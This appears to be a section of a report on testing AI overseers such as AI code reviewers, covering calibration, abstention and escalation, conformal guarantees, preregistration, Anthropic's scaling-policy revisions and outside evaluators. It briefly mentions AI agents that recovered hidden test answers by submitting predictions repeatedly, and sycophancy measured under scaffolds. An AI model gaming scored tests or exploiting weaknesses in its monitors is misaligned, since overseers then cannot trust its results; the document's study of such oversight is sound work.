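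A calibrated overseer can still be useless. Because 99% of changes are sound, the rubber stamp that approves every change would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 99% confidence each time. Its Brier score would be about 0.01, which is better than the new overseer's. But its confidence would be the same for every change, so it wouldn't help identify the faulty ones. This shows up in AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The rubber stamp would score 0.5, the same as guessing, while the new overseer scores 0.85.

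Real judges show the same split between calibration and AUROC. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) asked the model Llama-3.1-70B to pick the better of two chatbot replies and state its confidence. The stated confidence had a calibration error of 7.3 points, the lowest of the four methods compared, but an AUROC of only 0.47. They got a more useful signal by showing the model each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities it gave each reply. The calibration error rose to 11.2 points, but AUROC rose to 0.74. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that when models gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether documents were relevant to a search, every model's average confidence was over 95% both when it was right and when it was wrong.

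An accurate overseer can still be badly calibrated. If the new overseer reported 99.99% confidence in everything, it would still be right 96% of the time, but a company that believed it would expect one error a week and get 400. Miscalibration is often easy to repair. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) describes a correction that cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%. However, as Afrin and Shihab (2026) note in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, a correction that only rescales confidence leaves the verdicts in the same order, so AUROC stays the same. A company that escalates the 2,000 changes its overseer is least certain about needs that order to be right. It also needs calibration if it wants to read the confidence scores as probabilities.

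### Passing on doubtful changes

An overseer's coverage is the share of cases it judges, and its selective risk is its error rate on those cases. A risk-coverage curve shows how the error rate changes as coverage falls. To choose a point on the curve, the company can either fix the error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out.

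The table gives the curve for the new overseer, on the assumption that human reviewers take five minutes per change and misjudge 5% of the changes they receive.

| Changes the overseer judges | Its errors | Its error rate | Human errors on the rest | Total errors | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 4% | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 50 | 230 | 83 |
| 8,000 | 80 | 1% | 100 | 180 | 167 |
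| 5,000 | 25 | 0.5% | 250 | 275 | 417 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 500 | 500 | 833 |

Passing 2,000 changes to the reviewers cuts total errors from 400 to 180. Passing on more raises the total, because the overseer gets only 1.8% of the next 3,000 wrong, while the reviewers would get 5% of them wrong.

The 167 hours would take about four full-time reviewers and cost $16,700 at $100 an hour, or $76 per prevented error. That is worth paying even if every prevented error is a false alarm, which would have cost $100. But these are the hardest changes of the week, and five minutes each may not be enough. At half an hour each, review costs $100,000. If a missed fault costs $1,000, review pays for itself only if at least 87 of the 220 prevented errors are missed faults, and the week contains only 100 serious faults in total. AI-written code may also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites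 an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

The 5% error rate is probably too optimistic for the same reason. If reviewers got 16% of the hard changes wrong, they would make 320 errors on them, as many as the overseer would have made, and the company would have paid for reviews that didn't reduce the number of errors.

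### A method with a guarantee

A company that picks a confidence threshold by looking at last month's results may have been lucky with last month's sample. Researchers have worked on this problem for years. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, built an image classifier that could guarantee, with 99.9% probability, a 2% error rate on the almost 60% of images it judged. (An answer counted as right if the correct label was among its top five.)

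Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, brought this idea to AI judges. Their judge looks at two pieces of text and predicts which one most people would prefer. It works as follows:

1. To estimate its confidence, the judge imitates several people. Each prompt contains up to five examples of one person's past choices and asks which text that person would prefer. The method averages the resulting probabilities over up to five simulated people, so confidence is low when they disagree.
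2. The researchers collect about 500 cases for which they know the human preference. At each possible confidence threshold, they count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases above it, then calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate.
3. They begin with a very strict threshold and lower it for as long as the bound stays below the rate they can tolerate, α.
4. If a cheap model's confidence is below its threshold, the case goes to a stronger model. That model has its own threshold, which the researchers set using only the cases that earlier models passed on. If no model is confident enough, the case gets no verdict.

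The upper bound in the second step makes it less likely that a threshold passes by luck. Suppose α is 10%, the researchers want 90% confidence, and 200 cases lie above a threshold. The threshold passes if a single judge disagrees with people on up to 14 of them. It fails at 15, even though 15 in 200 is 7.5%, which is below α.

The guarantee is that

P(judge agrees with people | judge gives a verdict) ≥ 1 − α

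with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ covers the chance of an unlucky calibration set. If δ is 10%, at most one calibration set in ten will produce a threshold that breaks the promise.

To test this, Jung and colleagues randomly split their data 1,000 times. The table shows their results for judging summaries, with a target of 90% agreement.

| Method | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
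| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, with a threshold chosen without the upper bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, with the full method | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value failed more than half the time. The full method met the target about as often as guaranteed, and the two cheaper models gave more than half of its verdicts. These models are now old, but the guarantee does not depend on which models the company uses, and a weak judge only lowers coverage.

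The guarantee is about how often the judge agrees with people, so it doesn't rule out mistakes that people make too. It is also an average over all the cases the judge accepts, so the error rate on one kind of fault can be much higher.

Conformal risk control is a related and more general method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with any measure of loss that can only stay the same or fall as the system becomes more cautious. In the coding example, the loss could be 1 when the overseer approves a faulty change without human review, and 0 otherwise. The company then chooses the least cautious setting for which

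(total loss on n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where B is the largest possible loss on one case. With 999 known faults and α at 1%, the overseer may miss at most nine. The expected loss on the next case is then at most 1%, but this is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. After nine misses in 999, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 1.6%. An average also says little about disasters, and *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to control the average loss in the worst cases.

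### What strict targets cost

A strict error target can greatly reduce the share of cases a judge covers. In *SCOPE* (Badshah and colleagues, 2026), judges with a 10% error target covered between 25% and 98% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. With a 5% target, coverage on the hardest of the three main datasets fell to between 2% and 7%.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), the same team had a judge of factual answers search the web when it was unsure and abstain only if it remained unsure. With a 20% error target, this raised one judge's coverage on a set of real search questions from 7% to 82%. With a 5% target, coverage on the harder datasets was still close to zero. For a code reviewer, the equivalent of a web search might be running the program or reading more of the surrounding code.

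In both studies the error rate stayed within the target, but a judge that abstains on nearly everything can achieve that too. Neither study had people judge the cases where the judge abstained, so the results don't show how many errors would be left after escalation.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that shuffling the two together would not change their statistical pattern. A company breaks this assumption if it calibrates its overseer in January and changes its coding model in March.

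Afrin and Shihab tested how well a correction for overconfidence fitted on one kind of task works on another. They used 13 judges, most of them small, and eight tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarising. A standard correction fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. A simpler correction fitted on 16 labelled cases from the new task did harm in 9%. They also proved that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled cases alone without assumptions about how the tasks are related. Monitoring changes in accuracy is not enough either, because the same change can occur with perfect or very poor calibration.

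The overseer's accuracy can change when it judges a different model, even if the tasks stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark two models' answers to the same exam questions. Fiedler scored the judges with Youden's J, which equals 1 minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate. On biology, one judge scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. On mathematics, its two scores were nearly equal. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can happen when a new model writes in a different style or at greater length, because those differences trigger the judge's biases.

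Some shifts do little damage. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on replies from some chatbots and tested them on replies from others, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of trials. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches three months later, many of the pages had changed, but errors stayed below the target. Neither test involved a model that had been trained against the judge, which is the shift most likely to matter for an overseer used as a reward. It is sensible to label a fresh sample after every update. Sixteen labels may be enough to adjust the overseer's confidence, but checking an error rate of around 1% takes hundreds or thousands of labels.

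### How training changes confidence

Training the overseer can also damage its calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) followed a small model as it trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its average confidence rose from 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident even as its accuracy improved. They attribute this to rewarding only correct answers, which pushes the model to put all its probability on one answer.

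Whether training makes a model overconfident depends heavily on the method. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that one popular training algorithm, GRPO, caused overconfidence on questions with uncertain outcomes, while two others produced well-calibrated models. Removing one step from GRPO fixed the problem. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the trained versions of Qwen3 were better calibrated than the untrained ones at every size tested. Developers can also reward calibration directly by adding a measure like the Brier score to the reward, as *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes. Ma and colleagues found that this kind of reward lowered accuracy in their tests, and they avoided the loss by rewarding the answer and the stated confidence separately. A company should therefore measure calibration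 again each time it retrains its overseer.

If a company uses the same model to write and review code, the model may also be too confident in the code it wrote. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when a user supplies the same answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic cause of their poor calibration. The company could try presenting each change to the reviewing model as somebody else's work.

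### Guessing too much and abstaining too much

Under ordinary scoring, an overseer learns never to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing always scores at least as well as admitting doubt. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined score answers this way.

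They suggest stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. Because the company's reviewers are right 95% of the time, it could set t at 0.95, which makes the penalty 19 points. On the 1,000 changes it is least sure of, the new overseer would then score 780 − 19 × 220, or −3,400, if it guessed, and zero if it passed them on. Under ordinary scoring it would earn 780 points for guessing. If the company also counts its reviewers' time as a cost, t should be somewhat lower.

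An overseer can also fail by abstaining on everything difficult, much as some debate protocols return no answer when an argument is unstable. Suppose an overseer judges only the 2,000 simplest changes and makes no errors. The human reviewers then receive the other 8,000 changes and get 400 of them wrong. That is as many errors as the new overseer would make by judging everything, and the reviews take 667 hours of human work.

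Escalation also fails if the next judge is no better on the cases it receives. Jung and colleagues found that people agreed with each other less on the cases their judges escalated (82%, versus 90% on the rest), so human reviewers are likely to find these cases harder too. Reviewers may also become more lenient over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that approval of AI agents' code rose from 30.7% to 41.7% between January and July 2025, while approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise. Better code from the agents could explain part of the increase.

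A second AI model may repeat the first one's mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge made 84 errors with high confidence, and the median verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer in 73 of those cases. An overseer would never refer cases like these to a person, because it is confident in its verdicts. To find these errors, the company needs people to check a random sample of the confident verdicts.

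### A criterion for an overseer that abstains

A criterion for such an overseer should set limits on its coverage, its error rate on the changes it judges, and the error rate of the whole system after escalation. For example, the company could require that

- the overseer judges at least 75% of changes;
- the 95% upper bound on its error rate for those changes is below 1.5%;
- the 95% upper bound on the error rate for all changes, including those that people judge, is below 2.5%.

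Suppose the company tests the new overseer on 2,500 random changes. The overseer judges 2,000 and gets 20 wrong, for an upper bound of about 1.45% on its error rate. Reviewers judge the other 500, with the same five minutes they would have in real use, and get 25 wrong. Together they make 45 errors in 2,500 changes, for an upper bound of about 2.3%, so the overseer passes. The overseer that judged only the simplest changes would fail on coverage.

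These limits still count missed faults and false alarms equally. When the new overseer judges 8,000 changes a week and gets 80 wrong, all 80 could be serious faults. The company therefore needs a separate limit on missed faults, which it can test with changes it knows are seriously faulty. Suppose it tests 1,000 of these, and the overseer rejects 360, approves 40 and passes 600 to reviewers. If the reviewers miss 60 of those, the whole system misses 100 faults, or 10%. That is the most the company can accept when a fault costs $1,000, and it leaves no margin for chance. Most of the misses come from the reviewers, so giving them more time would probably help more than improving the overseer.

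## How to fix the criteria before the results arrive

These limits are useful only if the company sets them before it sees the results. Suppose the overseer and its reviewers had made 55 errors in the 2,500 test changes instead of 45. The 95% upper bound on their error rate would be about 2.7%, above the 2.5% limit. After months on the project, the managers could still try to justify a pass. They could decide that 3% was good enough all along, exclude changes in an old programming language that accounted for a third of the errors, compare the overseer with last year's weaker one, or draw another 2,500 changes and try again. Any of these might be reasonable. But if the managers wouldn't have considered any of them after a pass, the test had little chance of stopping them.

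### How an inadequate method passes

Retrying is the easiest case to calculate. If an inadequate method passes a test 5% of the time, its chance of failing all ten independent tries is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The last column of the table assumes that half of all candidate methods are adequate and that an adequate one passes 80% of the time.

| Tries allowed | Chance that an inadequate method passes | Share of accepted methods that are inadequate |
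|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 64% | 39% |

Choosing a metric, subset or baseline after seeing the results has a similar effect. With four metrics, five groups of changes and three baselines, the company has 60 comparisons to choose from. Because they overlap, an inadequate overseer has fewer chances to look good than it would in 60 independent tests, but it will still look good on at least one comparison far more than 5% of the time.

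This is more tempting with AI overseers than with human ones, because the AI reviewer's part of a 2,500-change test costs $1,250 at 50 cents per change, and an engineer can reword the reviewer's instructions in a minute. Vaccaro (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis, the models variously showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could even have picked three models that agreed and presented the agreement as a check on the result.

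### Preregistration

Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, method and analysis, with a date, before collecting the data. Medical researchers have registered clinical trials for decades, and psychologists adopted the practice after many of their findings failed to replicate. In a large 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

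Vaccaro proposes a template for experiments on AI agents in which researchers record the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the number of retries and the rule for reaching a conclusion. They also say in advance how they will treat unusable answers, because that choice can decide a result. Suppose the coding overseer sees 1,000 serious faults, catches 915, approves 60 and returns no readable verdict on 25. Its miss rate is 6.2% if the company leaves out the 25 and 8.5% if it counts them as misses.

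Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments cost little, because expense no longer discourages people from searching for a result. This is a reply to some economists, who have argued that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Publishing the code isn't a substitute, because readers can rerun the final version but can't see the ones the researchers abandoned.

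A harder objection is that researchers can explore first and register only what worked. The template therefore includes a field for how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers can lie about this, but if a team reports that it tried 15 prompts, readers have a reason to want a fresh test. Researchers can still explore freely if they label the results as exploratory.

Preregistration is still rare in AI safety testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is one attempt to encourage it. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. At a minimum, developers must say what results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. They may change it later if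 they acknowledge the change.

In an invented example, a developer tells two government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, such as scoring above the average expert on two or more benchmarks. Read literally, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues would also give full credit to a developer that admits it registered nothing. This makes the requirement weak, though the admission would be informative. McCaslin and colleagues also say they assess only the reporting, so a well-reported test can still be a bad one.

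### An equivalence margin in practice

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a preregistered study of whether models' safety scores change when developers wrap the models in scaffolds, the software that turns a model into an agent. It compared six models' direct answers on four safety benchmarks with their answers under three scaffolds, with 60,112 scored answers in total. In the first, ReAct, the model alternated between reasoning and using simple tools. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the answer. In the third, map-reduce, the model split each question into parts, answered them separately and combined the results.

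Gringras decided in advance to treat a difference of less than two percentage points as negligible. Testing whether a difference is that small is called equivalence testing. Unlike a non-inferiority trial, it limits the difference in both directions. To show equivalence, the whole 90% confidence interval must usually lie inside the margin.

ReAct lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.2. The drop was statistically significant but within the margin, so ReAct passed. The scaffold with a critic also passed, while map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points and failed. Without the margin, one writer could have cited the ReAct data to report that it significantly reduces safety, and another could have cited the same data to report that it makes no practical difference.

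The averages hid large differences. On questions that test sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct answers, each on a single benchmark, only four met the two-point margin. So if the software company sets a margin for its overseer, it should say whether the margin applies to the average or to each kind of fault.

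A preregistered measure can still be a poor one. Map-reduce usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing on the parts, so some of the fall in the score may come from the change in question format rather than from less safe behaviour. In a separate experiment, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended questions changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points.

The study departed from its registered plan in several ways. The questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them through an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison. The study also added a sixth model, used a different main statistical method, and, because of a configuration error, cut off the scaffolded models' answers at half the planned length. Gringras published a list of these deviations, so readers can judge whether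 they matter.

### Sealed scoring and an error budget

A registered threshold gives little protection if the developers can keep checking their score against it. The AI agents that recovered hidden answers by submitting predictions repeatedly are an extreme example. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, describe a stricter procedure, the Discovery Certification Protocol, for checking results produced by AI research agents. The agent's final output is fixed before anyone sees its score on the sealed test. The first requirement is

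lower confidence bound on (new result − baseline) ≥ minimum useful gain

and the researchers must set the minimum beforehand.

The same rule works for an overseer. Suppose a company's current AI reviewer misses 30% of serious faults, and the company decides that a replacement is worthwhile only if it cuts this by at least 15 percentage points. It tests both reviewers on 1,000 faults each, and the new one misses 10%. The gain is 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.6 to 23.4, so the new reviewer passes. With 200 faults each, the interval would run from 12.4 to 27.6, and the result would be inconclusive because the true gain could be above or below 15.

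A result can look impressive and still be inconclusive under criteria fixed in advance. In one of the audits, 16 of 30 agents reached the target when they received real experimental results, and none of 30 did when they received uninformative replies. The 99% confidence interval for this difference extended down to 9 percentage points, below the registered minimum of 30, so Ning and colleagues recorded the effect as inconclusive. They ran these audits themselves, and no independent body certified the results.

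Their second rule deals with retries. Before they start, researchers divide the total chance of a false pass they will accept among the audits they might run. Every audit they begin uses up its share, even if they abandon it because it is going badly. If the software company accepts a 5% chance of approving an inadequate overseer and wants up to five attempts, each attempt can have at most a 1% chance of a false pass. An overseer that has really improved can have another attempt, but on new faults.

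### How Anthropic's thresholds changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the longest public records of an AI company trying to set criteria in advance. It concerns catastrophic risks from whole models, but setting criteria for an overseer is difficult in the same way. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy, from September 2023, as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Models that reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, would need stricter safeguards.

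The table lists some of the later revisions, with reasons mainly from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with a reasoned case that a model is far enough from a threshold | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too strict, and the best tests change often |
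| October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six | The shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching it | Capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from a security standard | The relevant threats depend little on staff stealing the model |
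| February 2026 | Separated its own plans from stricter safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry | If one company pauses alone, less careful developers could take the lead |
| April and July 2026 | Reworded the threshold for automated AI research | The wording was ambiguous and hard to turn into something measurable |

Some of these changes followed a failure to meet the old rule. In its public log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late in 2024. It said the delay had improved the tests, and it then doubled the interval between rounds. For one test, it had also replaced the tasks specified in the policy with others it considered better. Neither lapse sounds dangerous, and the company disclosed both. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient.

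The threshold for automated AI research is the closest parallel to a problem with testing an overseer. One 2025 version of the threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but acknowledged that ruling this out took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.

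A survey of 16 employees provides some evidence, because they use the model every day and know what the job involves, but the sample is small. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, up to 17% of the staff could disagree with them. Colleagues also influence one another, and they may want their company's model to be released. The company could reduce these problems by deciding, before it sends out the survey, what to ask, whom to ask and how many "yes" answers would cross the threshold.

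Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic published the third version of the policy. Anthropic (2026) said it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. It also said that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It said it had applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold.

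By July 2026 the threshold for automated research was much higher. It now requires either a model that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, such as a doubling of its pace, that plausibly comes from automation. A constant pace would not cross the threshold, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic explains that it wants to identify the start of rapid self-improvement, and that a constant pace could simply continue.

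In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, sees some merit in the new policy because honesty about constraints is better than a promise Anthropic won't keep. But it points out that Anthropic still largely reports on itself, and that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise its policy, so people who relied on the earlier thresholds as firm limits had less protection than they thought.

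Anthropic has good reasons for replacing fixed tests with a reasoned case. But unless the company says beforehand what would defeat the case, nobody can tell which results would have led to the opposite decision.

### A full criterion for the coding overseer

The software company has an easier task than Anthropic, because it can collect faults and count how many get through. It might write down the following before the test.

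| Term | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Models | Named versions of the coding model and the AI reviewer, with the reviewer's exact instructions and settings |
| Setting | Internal software in which engineers can reverse any change and a missed serious fault costs about $1,000. Payment code is excluded, and the model can't delete live data |
| Reference answers | 1,000 serious faults in the mix found in real work, plus 300 hard ones, such as concurrency faults. Two senior engineers confirm each one before the test |
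| Overall miss rate | At most 80 of the 1,000, including faults that human reviewers miss and cases without a usable verdict |
| Miss rate on hard cases | At most 45 of the 300 |
| False alarms | At most 35 sound changes rejected in a random sample of 2,500 changes |
| Confidence | At least 97.5% for each limit: a true miss rate below 10% overall and 20% on hard cases, and a false alarm rate below 2% |
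| Training pressure | In three trial runs of twice the planned length, never more than ten missed serious faults per 10,000 changes |
| Abstention | The AI reviewer passes at most 20% of ordinary changes to people |
| Budget | 50 cents per change for the AI reviewer, and five minutes for each change that a person reviews |
| Attempts | Two a year, on different faults. Every test that starts counts |
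| If it fails | The current arrangement stays, and nobody uses the new verdicts to approve changes or to train the model |
| Retest | After a new version of either model, new instructions, a new kind of software, a cut in review time, growth beyond 12,000 changes a week, or six months |

The 10% limit comes from the company's budget of $10,000 a week for missed faults. The test limit is stricter, at 80 misses in 1,000 faults, because an overseer might pass by luck. One that really misses 10% has less than a one in 50 chance of passing on a single attempt, and under a 4% chance with two attempts. An overseer that misses 7% would pass about nine times in ten. One that misses 8% is within the budget but would fail nearly half the time, so the company would need a larger test to pass it reliably.

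Some terms, such as the five minutes per review, prevent the company from passing the test under conditions it won't keep in real use. The test faults should arrive mixed with ordinary work, since people who know they are checking planted faults will look harder. The company also has to retest if the work grows beyond 12,000 changes a week, because an overseer that misses 8% of faults would then let through about ten, which would use up the whole budget.

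This criterion would be far too weak for a use where one missed fault could ruin the company, and the company couldn't collect enough faults to test a much lower limit.

### When the threshold turns out to be wrong

People who set a threshold early know less than they will later, so they might reject a useful overseer for faults that turn out to be trivial, or accept one that misses a kind of fault nobody had thought of. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company in a fast-moving field will need to revise its tests, perhaps several times a year.

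One remedy is to decide in advance how the plan may change. Vaccaro gives the example of a pilot study in which the researchers agree beforehand that if accuracy is above 90%, they will switch to harder questions from a list they have already prepared. The software company could likewise commit to replacing the easiest half of the faults if the overseer catches all of them in a pilot.

The company can also set the loss it will accept separately from the test it uses to estimate that loss. The budget of $10,000 a week can stay the same while engineers add new kinds of faults to the test every month. Someone who wants to raise the budget then has to argue for accepting more damage, which is harder to present as a technical correction.

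Corrections after a result need the most care. Suppose the overseer misses 95 of the 1,000 faults and fails. Its developers recheck those 95 and find that 20 were harmless. Dropping these leaves 75 missed out of 980, which would pass at the same confidence level. But the developers had no reason to recheck the 905 faults that the overseer caught. If 100 of those were harmless too, the overseer missed 75 of 880 real faults. It still fails, because the limit for a test of that size is 70. The company could have prevented the false pass with a rule that any recheck must cover every test fault and be done by engineers who don't know which ones the overseer missed.

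For other changes, the company could follow these rules:

- The old threshold decides the current test, and a looser one applies only from the next test, on new faults.
- The company publishes the old wording, the new wording and the reason, along with the latest result under both.
- Somebody outside the team that built the overseer has to approve any loosening.
- Anyone can suspend the overseer at once if a new danger appears, without waiting for an amendment.

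Anthropic already does part of this. It publishes each new version of its policy, with a list of changes, no later than the day it takes effect, and its board has to approve the changes. Those rules don't require it to publish how its latest model would have fared under both the old and new thresholds. METR (2026) was more open about revising its own review. It expected Anthropic to change the report METR had reviewed, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

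### Who should judge

The team that built the overseer knows it best and has the most to lose if it fails. Company managers have a similar conflict of interest when a product is waiting to be released. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the company's oversight trust asks for it, or if the model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information.

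In October 2026 Anthropic went further. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a team from METR the kind of access its employees have, and said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for InternetUA, describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, but not what was removed. In November 2026 OpenAI also gave access to outside evaluators, again with limits.

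Critics doubt that this is independent oversight. Shortly before the arrangement began, SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

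The criticism about authority seems the strongest. The access lets METR check claims it would otherwise have to take on trust, and the right to publish makes it harder to hide a bad result. But METR can't stop a release, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Access also doesn't guarantee a good test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well. Hugging Face was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

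The software company could pay a testing firm to check its code reviewer instead of bringing six outsiders into its offices. The firm would collect the faults, keep them sealed, run the test and send the result to the board and the developers at the same time. Its fee should be the same whether the overseer passes or fails, and it should have enough time to examine odd results before the launch date. The managers would still decide how much damage the company can accept, since they answer for it. The testing firm would hold a dated copy of the criterion the managers had agreed to, and they would have to give written reasons for using an overseer that failed.
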